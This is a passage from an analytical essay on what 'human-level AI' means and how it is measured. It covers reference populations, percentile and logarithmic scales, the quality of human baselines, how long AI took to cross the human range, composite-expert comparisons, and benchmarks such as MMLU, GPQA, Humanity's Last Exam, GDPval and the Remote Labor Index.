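A general system qualifies for a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify the proportion, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent, since individual people also have gaps in their abilities.

The bottom level compares a system with unskilled people, and the next level, "Competent", compares it with skilled people. A system can therefore be much better than an unskilled person without reaching "Competent". The imaginary translation program beats 99.3 per cent of humanity and is still below that level.

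*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI", although that standard is based on the median skilled adult. The two standards are nearly the same for conversation, which almost everyone can manage. They are far apart for translating Portuguese or reading an X-ray, because the median human scores close to zero and the median skilled adult does such work professionally. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its reference person, which is stricter than the median human but does not require professional training in each task.

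Burnell and colleagues, whose 2026 paper shares three authors with the levels paper, instead propose a sample demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want a wide sample, but they also want to know how systems will do in real situations, which call on abilities that people usually develop fully only as adults and often through schooling. The tests would cover ten mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

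The resulting profile gives, for each faculty, the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns. A system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample in each. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. Whether a single person could have such a profile is a separate question about breadth.

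The change of group makes sense for the newer tests that measure abilities such as attention and memory. Every healthy adult has these, so *s* is close to 1 and there is little reason to exclude the unskilled. The change makes less sense for problem solving, which Burnell and colleagues define as solving problems in particular domains. Few people in a representative sample know any given domain well, so a system could beat 99 per cent of them at surgical planning and still be worse than most surgeons. Burnell and colleagues concede that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they ask for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a profile that looks perfect.

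It also considers a harder test, in which the system must match the best member of the sample in every faculty, and notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. If a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, one can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 people in 1,000 would beat it. If the sample was drawn from all humanity, about 24 million people could still be better. Random sampling therefore cannot show that a machine has reached Morris and colleagues' top level. Chess can come much closer to showing this, because its strong players are well known and compete against each other.

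### A scale for rare abilities

Percentiles also squeeze the most able people together. Someone who is one in a thousand stands at 99.9 and someone who is one in a million at 99.9999, which looks like hardly any difference. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, proposed scales on which each step up means that a fixed fraction as many people succeed. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, then tried to tie those scales to the population of the world. In their version, the level of a task is

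*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's people who would succeed at it and *B* is the factor by which that share falls at each step. With *B* = 10:

| Who succeeds | *p* | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0 |
| Half of all people | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One person in ten | 0.1 | 1 |
| One person in a thousand | 0.001 | 3 |
| One person in a million | 0.000001 | 6 |
| One person among 8 billion | 0.000000000125 | 9.9 |

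The scale doesn't cover tasks that no individual can do, such as a job that only a large organisation can finish. For these tasks, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level.

Zhou and colleagues began with rubrics that describe levels of difficulty for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric runs from 0 to "5 or above". For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks against the rubrics, after five of the researchers had rated a sample to check that its ratings agreed with theirs.

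A system's ability is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding copies of the hardest questions to the test could lower the model's score below 40 per cent, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

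Zhou and colleagues estimated from education statistics that about one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> can answer a question at level *l*. A question that one person in a thousand can answer is therefore at level 4 instead of 3. Under their stricter definition, a random group of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people should have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one who succeeds, which puts the same question at about 3.5. A level quoted without its formula can be off by a whole step, which is a factor of ten in the number of people.

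Romero and colleagues wanted measurements of people rather than a rubric's judgements about questions. They took questions with published human results from five sources, including PISA, which tests 15-year-olds around the world, TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren in mathematics and science, and ICAR, a public collection of reasoning tests. None of these samples represents the world's population, so the researchers had a language model estimate what percentage of humanity would answer each question correctly. They gave it the question and its answer, a description of the people who took the test, their success rate and a description of humanity as a whole. The estimate had to allow for age, access to schooling, what people forget after leaving school, health and language.

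Nobody knows the true percentages for humanity, so the researchers checked the method on a problem with a known answer. They gave each of five models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or younger participants, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the same test. An error of 0.03 is three percentage points.

| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the models' estimates | 0.03–0.04 | 0.12–0.16 |
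| Correlation of the estimates with the true rates | 0.92–0.98 | about 0.5–0.7 |
| Correlation if the subgroup's rate is left unadjusted | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models roughly halved the average error, which was 0.07 when the subgroup's rate was left unadjusted. On TIMSS, which covers many countries and a wider range of material, the unadjusted rates followed the true rates better than the models' estimates did. Romero and colleagues expect better models and calibration to close the gap. For now, the adjustment can make estimates less accurate on the varied, international data needed for an estimate of the whole world.

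The check is also easier than the real task. Each subgroup is part of the group whose rate the model has to predict, so the model starts close to the answer. The world's adults differ from a class of thirteen-year-olds much more than the girls in that class differ from the whole class. Romero and colleagues add that language models have Western and English-speaking biases, and that their errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance. The scale could end up measuring difficulty for everyone by one culture's schooling.

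Small errors in estimating what fraction of people can answer a question matter most at the top of the scale. If half of all people can answer it, an error of 0.03 in that fraction moves the question's level only to between 0.28 and 0.33. If one in a thousand can, overestimating the fraction by 0.03 lowers the level from 3 to 1.5. The method has therefore worked best for fairly common abilities, where ordinary percentiles already work, and remains largely untested for the rare abilities the logarithmic scale was introduced for.

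The calibration exposed a fault in the original rubrics. Zhou and colleagues had intended every step to mean ten times fewer people, or *B* = 10. For each ability, Romero and colleagues selected the questions on which it was the main demand, averaged their estimated difficulty at each rubric level and fitted a straight line. A slope of *m* gives *B* = 10<sup>*m*</sup>. *B* was about 32 for volume (how long a task takes a competent person), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition and 5.1 for knowledge. Level 3 therefore corresponds to about one person in 33,000 for volume but one in 130 for knowledge, so an AI rated 3 on both rubrics would be matching far rarer people on volume. For comprehension, *B* was close to 1, meaning about as many people answer the supposedly harder questions as the easier ones, so that rubric gives almost no information about how rare an ability is.

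### Ten volunteers and a percentage

Few benchmarks have human data even this good. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations. According to Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, the review found that many baselines used small samples or people who were easy to recruit, gave the people and the models different questions, or reported no uncertainty.

Small samples, unrepresentative volunteers and mismatched questions can each reverse the conclusion about whether a model outperforms people. If 7 of 10 volunteers pass a test, the true pass rate for people like them could plausibly be anything from 35 to 93 per cent, so a model that passes 80 per cent of the time may be better or worse than they are. Graduate student volunteers will make a model look weak compared with "humans", and bored online workers will make it look strong. If the volunteers answered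 only some of the questions the model did, the difference in scores may come from which questions they were given.

Better reporting would expose most of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources those people could use and any differences between the test they took and the model's. If there was no human comparison, developers should explain why it was not appropriate or feasible. A developer could meet these requirements with only ten volunteers, but readers would know how small the sample was.

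### From beginner to champion

The choice of human would matter much less if AI went from matching the weakest human to matching the strongest in a few months. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence that suggests it might. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left, and the line continues far to the right. He objects to the everyday scale, which has the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argues that the distance between the two men is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because they have the same brain parts and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and told him that Einstein belonged well off to the right.

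Yudkowsky's claim is about designs. AI Impacts notes that people sometimes extend it to development effort, arguing that once AI reaches the human range, it will cross it quickly. That version can be tested, because AI has already crossed the range in several tasks.

| Task | Years to reach the bottom of the human range | Years from there to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 (1957–2006) |
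| Go | At most 19 | More than 30 (before 1987–2017) |
| Recognising objects in photographs | More than 14 | 3, to the level of a trained person |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which rise or fall with a player's results. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest rating any person had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. One of the first complete chess programs probably played at about 800 in 1957, though the sources for early ratings are poor. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts concludes that AI passed the top of the human range in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902.

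The programs kept improving and had reached 3,558 points by July 2020. They gained about 43 points a year within the human range and 47 a year above it, so their average rate of improvement changed little after they passed the human level.

Go programs took at least three decades to cross the range of human skill. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts them above human beginners by 1987 and above the best player in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs needed about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. In draughts, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and in 1994 another beat the second-highest-rated player in history.

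Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, used the four decades that chess programs took to cross the human range as evidence against a rapid jump from ordinary human ability to Einstein's. AI Impacts also gives two reasons why the similarity of human brains does not imply that AI will cross that range quickly. First, runners' bodies are nearly identical in design, yet the fastest run a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre runners need. Second, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that does not mean the machine is easy to improve. Harmful mutations could likewise create large differences between people, however hard it is to build a better mind.

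These arguments show that similar brains don't imply a fast crossing of the human range. They don't settle how quickly AI will cross that range in other abilities, and AI Impacts admits that most of its examples are board games. In image recognition, by contrast, programs took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person but only 3 more to reach that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Yudkowsky's picture would lead us to expect this long approach and short crossing, although a trained person is not necessarily the best person.

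More recent crossings have also been fast. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses scores on technical and scientific benchmarks to put human groups and AI models on one scale of ability. On that scale, AI passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own domains during 2025. It is projected to pass top performers in October 2027, with a 95 per cent interval from May 2027 to March 2028, although the human data behind the scale is sparse. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that between 2023 and 2026 AI passed documented expert baselines in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software engineering benchmarks and structured medical diagnosis. They report that in July 2026 people were still well ahead at judging what they know and at learning from few examples.

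If the projection holds, AI will have crossed the human range on technical tests in about five years, a tenth of the time it took at chess. Part of the difference must come from the money and computing power now going into AI, which a comparison in years leaves out. The groups being compared also differ from Yudkowsky's. An average person does badly on graduate chemistry questions mainly because she hasn't studied chemistry, and a model can easily make up that gap by training on the textbooks. But even five years is a long time for the truth of "AI has reached human level" to depend on which group of people is meant.

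### The objection that "human" names no standard

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no definite reference point, whichever person is chosen as the standard. People differ by culture, upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no canonical set of tasks on which to compare them, no agreed way to combine their abilities and no fixed budget of time or equipment. Majumdar calls the claim that a system performs at human level a sociological comparison, unfit as a theoretical definition.

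He also argues that people are not general problem solvers in any formal sense, because they are adapted to a narrow range of environments. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and they find conversation easy only because they grew up with its regularities. This argument would apply even if the human chosen were representative. It counts against using humans to define generality, but not against the individual target, since a system can match what a person can do even if she can't do everything.

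The objection about reference groups is correct about the phrase on its own, but stating a population answers most of it. Two laboratories could check, and could find false, the claim that a system scores "above the median of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, on these tests, with the same tools". Majumdar's conclusion allows for this, since he holds that absolute claims about AGI are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, the measure of performance and the resources. Doctors use the same kind of convention when they call a blood pressure normal for a stated population, and they can do so without believing that any one human is the standard.

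The statement also needs a date and a rule about which tools people may use, because human performance changes over time and depends on tools. AI Impacts suspects that the record human chess rating is higher than it would have been without computers, because the best players learn from them. Morris and colleagues observe that the fair comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids, because such a driver would otherwise be on the road.

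The comparison also depends on the mix of tasks, which specifying a population does not settle. Suppose a machine succeeds at 90 per cent of calculations and 50 per cent of negotiations, while the median adult succeeds at 50 per cent of calculations and 90 per cent of negotiations. On a test that is 70 per cent calculation and 30 per cent negotiation, the machine scores 78 and the adult 62. If those proportions are reversed, the same machine scores 62 and the same adult 78.

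## Breadth across many fields and one person's expertise

Choosing a fair mix of tasks is hard because people specialise. Few people know medicine, law and physics, so designers of tests that cover all three often compare the AI with a *composite expert*, an imaginary person who has the best specialist's score in each field. The scores below are invented.

| | Medicine | Law | Physics | Average |
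|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 87 | 30 | 36 | 51 |
| Lawyer | 33 | 84 | 27 | 48 |
| Physicist | 36 | 33 | 93 | 54 |
| Composite expert | 87 | 84 | 93 | 88 |
| Machine | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The machine has a higher average than any of the three people, but it has not met the individual target for any of them, because each beats it in their own field. Equalling the composite expert is harder still. In the notation used earlier, the composite expert's score in activity *a* is the largest *h(p, a)* that any person *p* achieves, so the machine has to equal a different person in each activity. Even equalling the composite expert would not meet the collective target, which includes what people achieve together.

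### Two tests and their experts

The expert score of 89.8 per cent on MMLU, the test of 57 academic subjects, is a composite estimate, and no expert sat the whole test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents 15,908 questions from practice exams and other free sources, ranging from elementary school to professional level. To estimate expert performance, the researchers used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where a subject came from a real exam. For the US medical licensing exams, that was about 87 per cent. Where they had no such figure, they made an educated guess. Unspecialised workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scored 34.5 per cent, and random guessing would score 25 per cent.

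A model that averages 90 per cent on this test may not match any specialist, because it can score below a good medical student in medicine and make up the marks in another subject. The average already hid such differences in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent overall, but 69 per cent on US foreign policy and 26 per cent on college chemistry.

GPQA, a test by David Rein and colleagues, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 per cent right, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent, although they spent over 30 minutes on average with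 unrestricted use of the web.

The gap between 34 and 65 per cent understates the difference in knowledge, because each question has four options and guessing alone would score about 25 per cent. If a person knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, her expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 34 per cent then corresponds to knowing 12 per cent of the answers, and 65 per cent to knowing 53 per cent. People able to earn a doctorate in one science did only slightly better than guessing on questions from another.

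Models no longer show this pattern. Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39 per cent on it when the test came out. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 93.8 per cent by December 2025. That score is not comparable with the specialists' 65 per cent, which comes from the full test. The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so the selection raises the experts' score and lowers the outsiders'. But a single model answered the questions in all three sciences, which none of the specialists had to do.

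### How many people are good at everything

The ten-faculty profile that Burnell and colleagues proposed raises the same problem for more basic abilities. Being above the median in all ten is rarer than it sounds. If the abilities were independent, a person's chance of doing so would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so human abilities are not independent. Suppose that scores on the ten abilities follow a normal distribution and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Each ability can then be written as *S* + *Eᵢ*, where *S* is shared by all ten abilities, *Eᵢ* is specific to ability *i*, and all eleven parts are independent and have the same normal distribution centered on zero. A person is above the median in all ten abilities when every *Eᵢ* is greater than −*S*. Because −*S* has the same distribution as each *Eᵢ*, the probability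 of this is the probability that a particular one of eleven independent draws from the same distribution is the lowest, which is 1 in 11.

| | Independent abilities | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median in all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| People in a world of 8 billion | 7.8 million | 727 million |
| In the top 1 per cent in all ten | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 106,000 |
| People in a world of 8 billion | 0.00000000008 | about 75,000 |

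If ten abilities were independent, nobody would be expected to be in the top 1 per cent in all of them. Even with the correlation between abilities, at most tens of thousands of people would be. A machine at the median in every ability therefore has a rarer profile than "median" suggests, and how rare depends heavily on the correlations.

One person's professional expertise is narrower than this model suggests. Talents for surgery and number theory may well go together, but the years a person spends learning one are not available for the other, so the correlation between the two skills among working adults could be close to zero or even negative.

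### Ten domains and one score

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which compares an AI with a well-educated adult and explicitly rules out a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know. The paper divides cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on tests of human ability. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

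| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tests are simple for people. GPT-5 earned no points for long-term memory, which requires a system to recall yesterday's conversation or keep applying a preference a user stated last week. Products often appear to remember because their makers work around this weakness, for example by giving the model a long record of earlier exchanges to read. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated experience.

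The project's page gives no scores for models later than GPT-5, so the 57 per cent describes the technology of 2025. The score also depends on weighting the ten domains equally. If long-term storage counted for 20 points and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would score 51.

A single total is one of several ways to summarise a profile, and the choice of summary can change which system looks best. The table compares GPT-5 with two invented systems.

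| Profile | Average | Lowest domain | Domains with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 2 |
| An even system: 5 points in every domain | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A narrow system: 10 points in four domains, none elsewhere | 40% | 0% | 4 |

GPT-5 has the best average, the even system has the best minimum, and the narrow system has full marks in the most domains. The minimum is most relevant to matching one person, since a machine has to equal that person in every activity. But it measures progress poorly, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a minimum of zero. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that their total score can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero for long-term memory storage, which would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

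They also concede that a perfect score describes someone who has mastered all ten domains, which is more than a university degree implies. By the arithmetic above, such people could be uncommon. One person might meet the definition, but it requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests.

### The last exam and the first

Nobody could pass the recent test *Humanity's Last Exam*, which covers more than 100 subjects at about PhD level. Another recent test, *Humanity's First Exam*, asks questions that most people can answer.

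The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium created the Last Exam because models were scoring above 90 per cent on MMLU, which left little room to tell them apart (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). More than 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed. The organisers tested each proposed question on AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly (Live Science, *Acing this new AI exam*, 2026). About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions passed this step, and 2,500 made the final exam. One surviving question asks for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology.

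Human experts score around 90 per cent in their own domains, but that figure again combines many people, each tested in their own field. If the exam had 100 subjects of equal size, a person who scored 90 per cent in one and zero in the rest would get 0.9 per cent overall. OpenAI's o1, which led at the launch in January 2025 with 8.3 per cent, would have scored about nine times as much as that person, though far less than the experts' combined figure. By February 2026 the best score was 48.4 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, has since adopted a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on it and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 64 per cent, though the change of questions makes these scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

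*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) started from AI mistakes that people had posted on social media. Its questions are easy to explain, need no special knowledge and make a leading model's failure look absurd. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related versions, and 316 of the questions include an image, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

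The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then required a model to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on all four versions. By that rule, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Rojas points out that small error rates matter for long jobs. If a system has a 97 per cent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it is more likely than not to make a mistake within 23 steps, because its chance of getting them all right is 0.97²³, or just under one half.

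Model performance influenced which questions each exam included. The Last Exam left out questions that models could already answer, and at least one of five models had to fail each original question in the First Exam at least once in four tries. So neither score estimates how models do on ordinary questions, whether hard or easy. People also make mistakes when they answer many similar questions in a row, so a fair human comparison would apply the consistency rule to them as well.

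When the target is one human, the easy exam matters more, because a single gap in an ability that everyone shares weakens the claim to have matched a human more than many gaps in specialised knowledge do. A machine that cannot name Jason's great-grandfather has failed to match a classicist but might still match billions of other people, whereas one that cannot reliably count mugs has failed to match almost any sighted adult.

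### Why combining models does not fill the gaps

Most of the remaining gaps are in vision. Kelly and colleagues traced 73 per cent of the wrong answers on their exam to visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test that measures 21 visual abilities separately, no model got more than 27.5 per cent of the counting questions right. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that call for visual intuition, such as judging whether an object would fit through a gap. In 53 per cent of the failures, the model misperceived something visible. In another 41 per cent, it failed to infer something the picture implied, and only 5 per cent came from errors in abstract reasoning.

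People who say that "AI" can do something often combine the best results of several models, just as the composite expert combines the best results of several people. Artificial Analysis found in October 2026 that six different models each led at least one of its nine evaluations. A developer could build a single system with these combined strengths by sending each question to the model that handles it best, which is far easier than training a surgeon as a mathematician.

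Combining models helps only where their weaknesses differ. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, when five or more models failed the same task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to *HumanSightBench*, the test had 461 questions, out of 2,876, that none of the eight models tested had solved in any of three attempts. Even a perfect method of choosing among those models would have left these questions, 16 per cent of the test, unsolved.

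### Forty-four occupations and 240 freelance projects

Exams leave out most of what people do at work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations took from their own jobs. A task might require a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's version with a human's, without knowing which is which, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

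At launch, the best model won or tied just under half of them. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Buntz says the model worked at 11 times the professionals' speed for less than 1 per cent of the cost. OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the model's predecessor did, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

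GDPval's human baseline is another composite, since no one works in all 44 of its occupations. Its average score can also hide large differences between occupations. A model that won every comparison in 31 occupations and lost every one in the other 13 would score about 70 per cent, as would a model that won 70 per cent of the comparisons in every occupation.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, produced a very different result. It consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, video production and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time, Manus, met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Much stronger models have appeared since,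 so this figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the gap between two tests from the same period needs an explanation.

Part of the difference is due to length. The freelance projects took people nearly 29 hours on average, against about seven for a GDPval task. If a project has ten parts, and an AI does each part acceptably 70 per cent of the time, the whole project will be acceptable only 2.8 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰), assuming that the parts succeed or fail independently. GDPval tasks also tend to involve documents and calculations, whereas many of the freelance projects end in a video, a building plan or a three-dimensional model, which the AI has to inspect visually to find its own mistakes. The instructions also matter, since GDPval gives the model a well-specified task with the relevant files attached.

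Newer tests with a pass-or-fail rule also produce lower scores than GDPval did. FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 programming tasks from real software projects, gives credit only if the project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46 per cent in Artificial Analysis's October results. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis. An employer who wants to replace one worker needs to know how often the finished job is usable, which GDPval's comparison of single products, averaged over 44 occupations, does not measure.

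### Whether breadth produces depth

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, even though they had taken in a large part of recorded human knowledge. Patel suggested that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice, for example, that a substance relieving a symptom in one disease might treat another disease with the same symptom. Many people have repeated the question since.

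One possible answer was that the models knew facts without being able to use them. In 2020, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had found that GPT-3 could expand the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations but calculated (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. Nine of its ten weakest MMLU subjects were technical ones that rely on mathematics or calculation.

In *AGI as Second Being*, Wang and Ji (2025) give a philosophical version of that answer. They argue that breadth grows out of depth and cannot replace it. To have depth, they say, a system must generate new concepts that organise experience better than the old ones, reconcile its ideas when they conflict and give reasons for them, and keep a coherent identity over time. They compare existing models to a parrot reciting verse and describe the models' output as statistical recombination.

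Mathematical results from 2026 have made part of this debate out of date. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The company's model Claude found the proof, with guidance from Alpöge on the approach, and a computer checked every step. The proof also covers the generalised form of the hypothesis, which applies to a wider family of functions. Kelly and colleagues mention the proof in the introduction to their exam, along with AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Generations of specialists had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so on this one task Claude did better than any person had.

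Patel's original question, about a single discovery, therefore has an answer. The view that models are strong on knowledge but weak at reasoning is also out of date. On the refined Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78 per cent of the reasoning questions right, but 58 and 50 per cent of the knowledge questions. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but these models are now weaker at recalling obscure facts than at reasoning.

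It is less clear whether *breadth* produced the discovery. A computer can check a proof without an experiment, but it can't check Patel's medical example that way. Developers can therefore train a model on enormous numbers of mathematical attempts and reward the correct ones, and the model could become a deep mathematician even if it knew nothing about medicine. A series of discoveries that depend on combining facts from distant fields would be better evidence for Patel's idea. The proof is stronger evidence against Wang and Ji's claim that models only recombine what they have read, unless they count a new proof of a famous conjecture as recombination, in which case much of human mathematics is recombination too. The proof doesn't address their condition about identity over time, which resembles the long-term memory for which GPT-5 scored zero.

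Depth in one field does not guarantee breadth either. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape and computer performance as a rising flood. He placed arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He expected the flood to cover the peaks too within about half a century. AI can now do a very hard task of the kind he placed in the foothills, but it still can't reliably count coffee mugs, which a child finds easy.

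### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Some researchers think breadth is the wrong goal because humans do not have it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for years that human intelligence is specialised. He accepts "human-level" and "cat-level" as descriptions, but says there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks people believe their own intelligence is general because they cannot imagine the tasks they are unable to grasp.

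LeCun's main example, which Yampolskiy also quotes, is the optic nerve. It has about a million fibres from each eye, and the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points in the scene. Suppose a surgeon inserted a device that shuffled the fibres in a fixed but random order. No information would be lost, and the cognitive task would be the same except that the signals were relabelled. Yet LeCun is confident that the patient would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy, because the brain is adapted to the usual layout.

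Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied to LeCun in December 2025 that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it meets, but said the brain's design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people had invented chess and built airliners even though their brains had not evolved to do either.

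LeCun replied with a calculation. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. A yes-or-no judgement about what the eye sees assigns an answer to each input, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible judgements. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) possible arrangements, so it can make only a tiny fraction of those judgements.

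The calculation is correct, but by its standard nothing could be called general. Almost all of those judgements follow no pattern and could only be stored as an immense list, so no computer that fits in the universe could make more than a tiny fraction of them either. The shuffled nerve is a better argument, because a computer could plausibly do what the patient cannot. Nearby points in a scene tend to change together, and a program could use this to work out the original order of the fibres.

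The phrase about enough time is a weak point in Hassabis's reply. A person of ordinary talent might learn surgery, number theory, or a dozen languages, but one working life is too short for her to learn all of them. The individual target concerns what a person can do now rather than what she could learn.

### Definitions that no human meets

If generality means doing everything that any human can do, no human is generally intelligent. Aguirre noted that his own definition of AGI, which requires matching top experts in every field, also excludes every human. Critics object that a definition of human-level intelligence should include at least some humans, and preferably most.

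A common proposal for an easier standard is that an AI should be able to do half of all human jobs. Whether any person could meet this standard depends on how jobs are counted. If each job is weighted by the number of people who do it, a quick learner who spoke every language might manage half after a few weeks' training in each, because so many people work as shop assistants, drivers, cleaners and clerks. If each occupation counts once, so that cashier and neurosurgeon have equal weight, half the list would include hundreds of skilled trades and professions, and nobody could learn them all.

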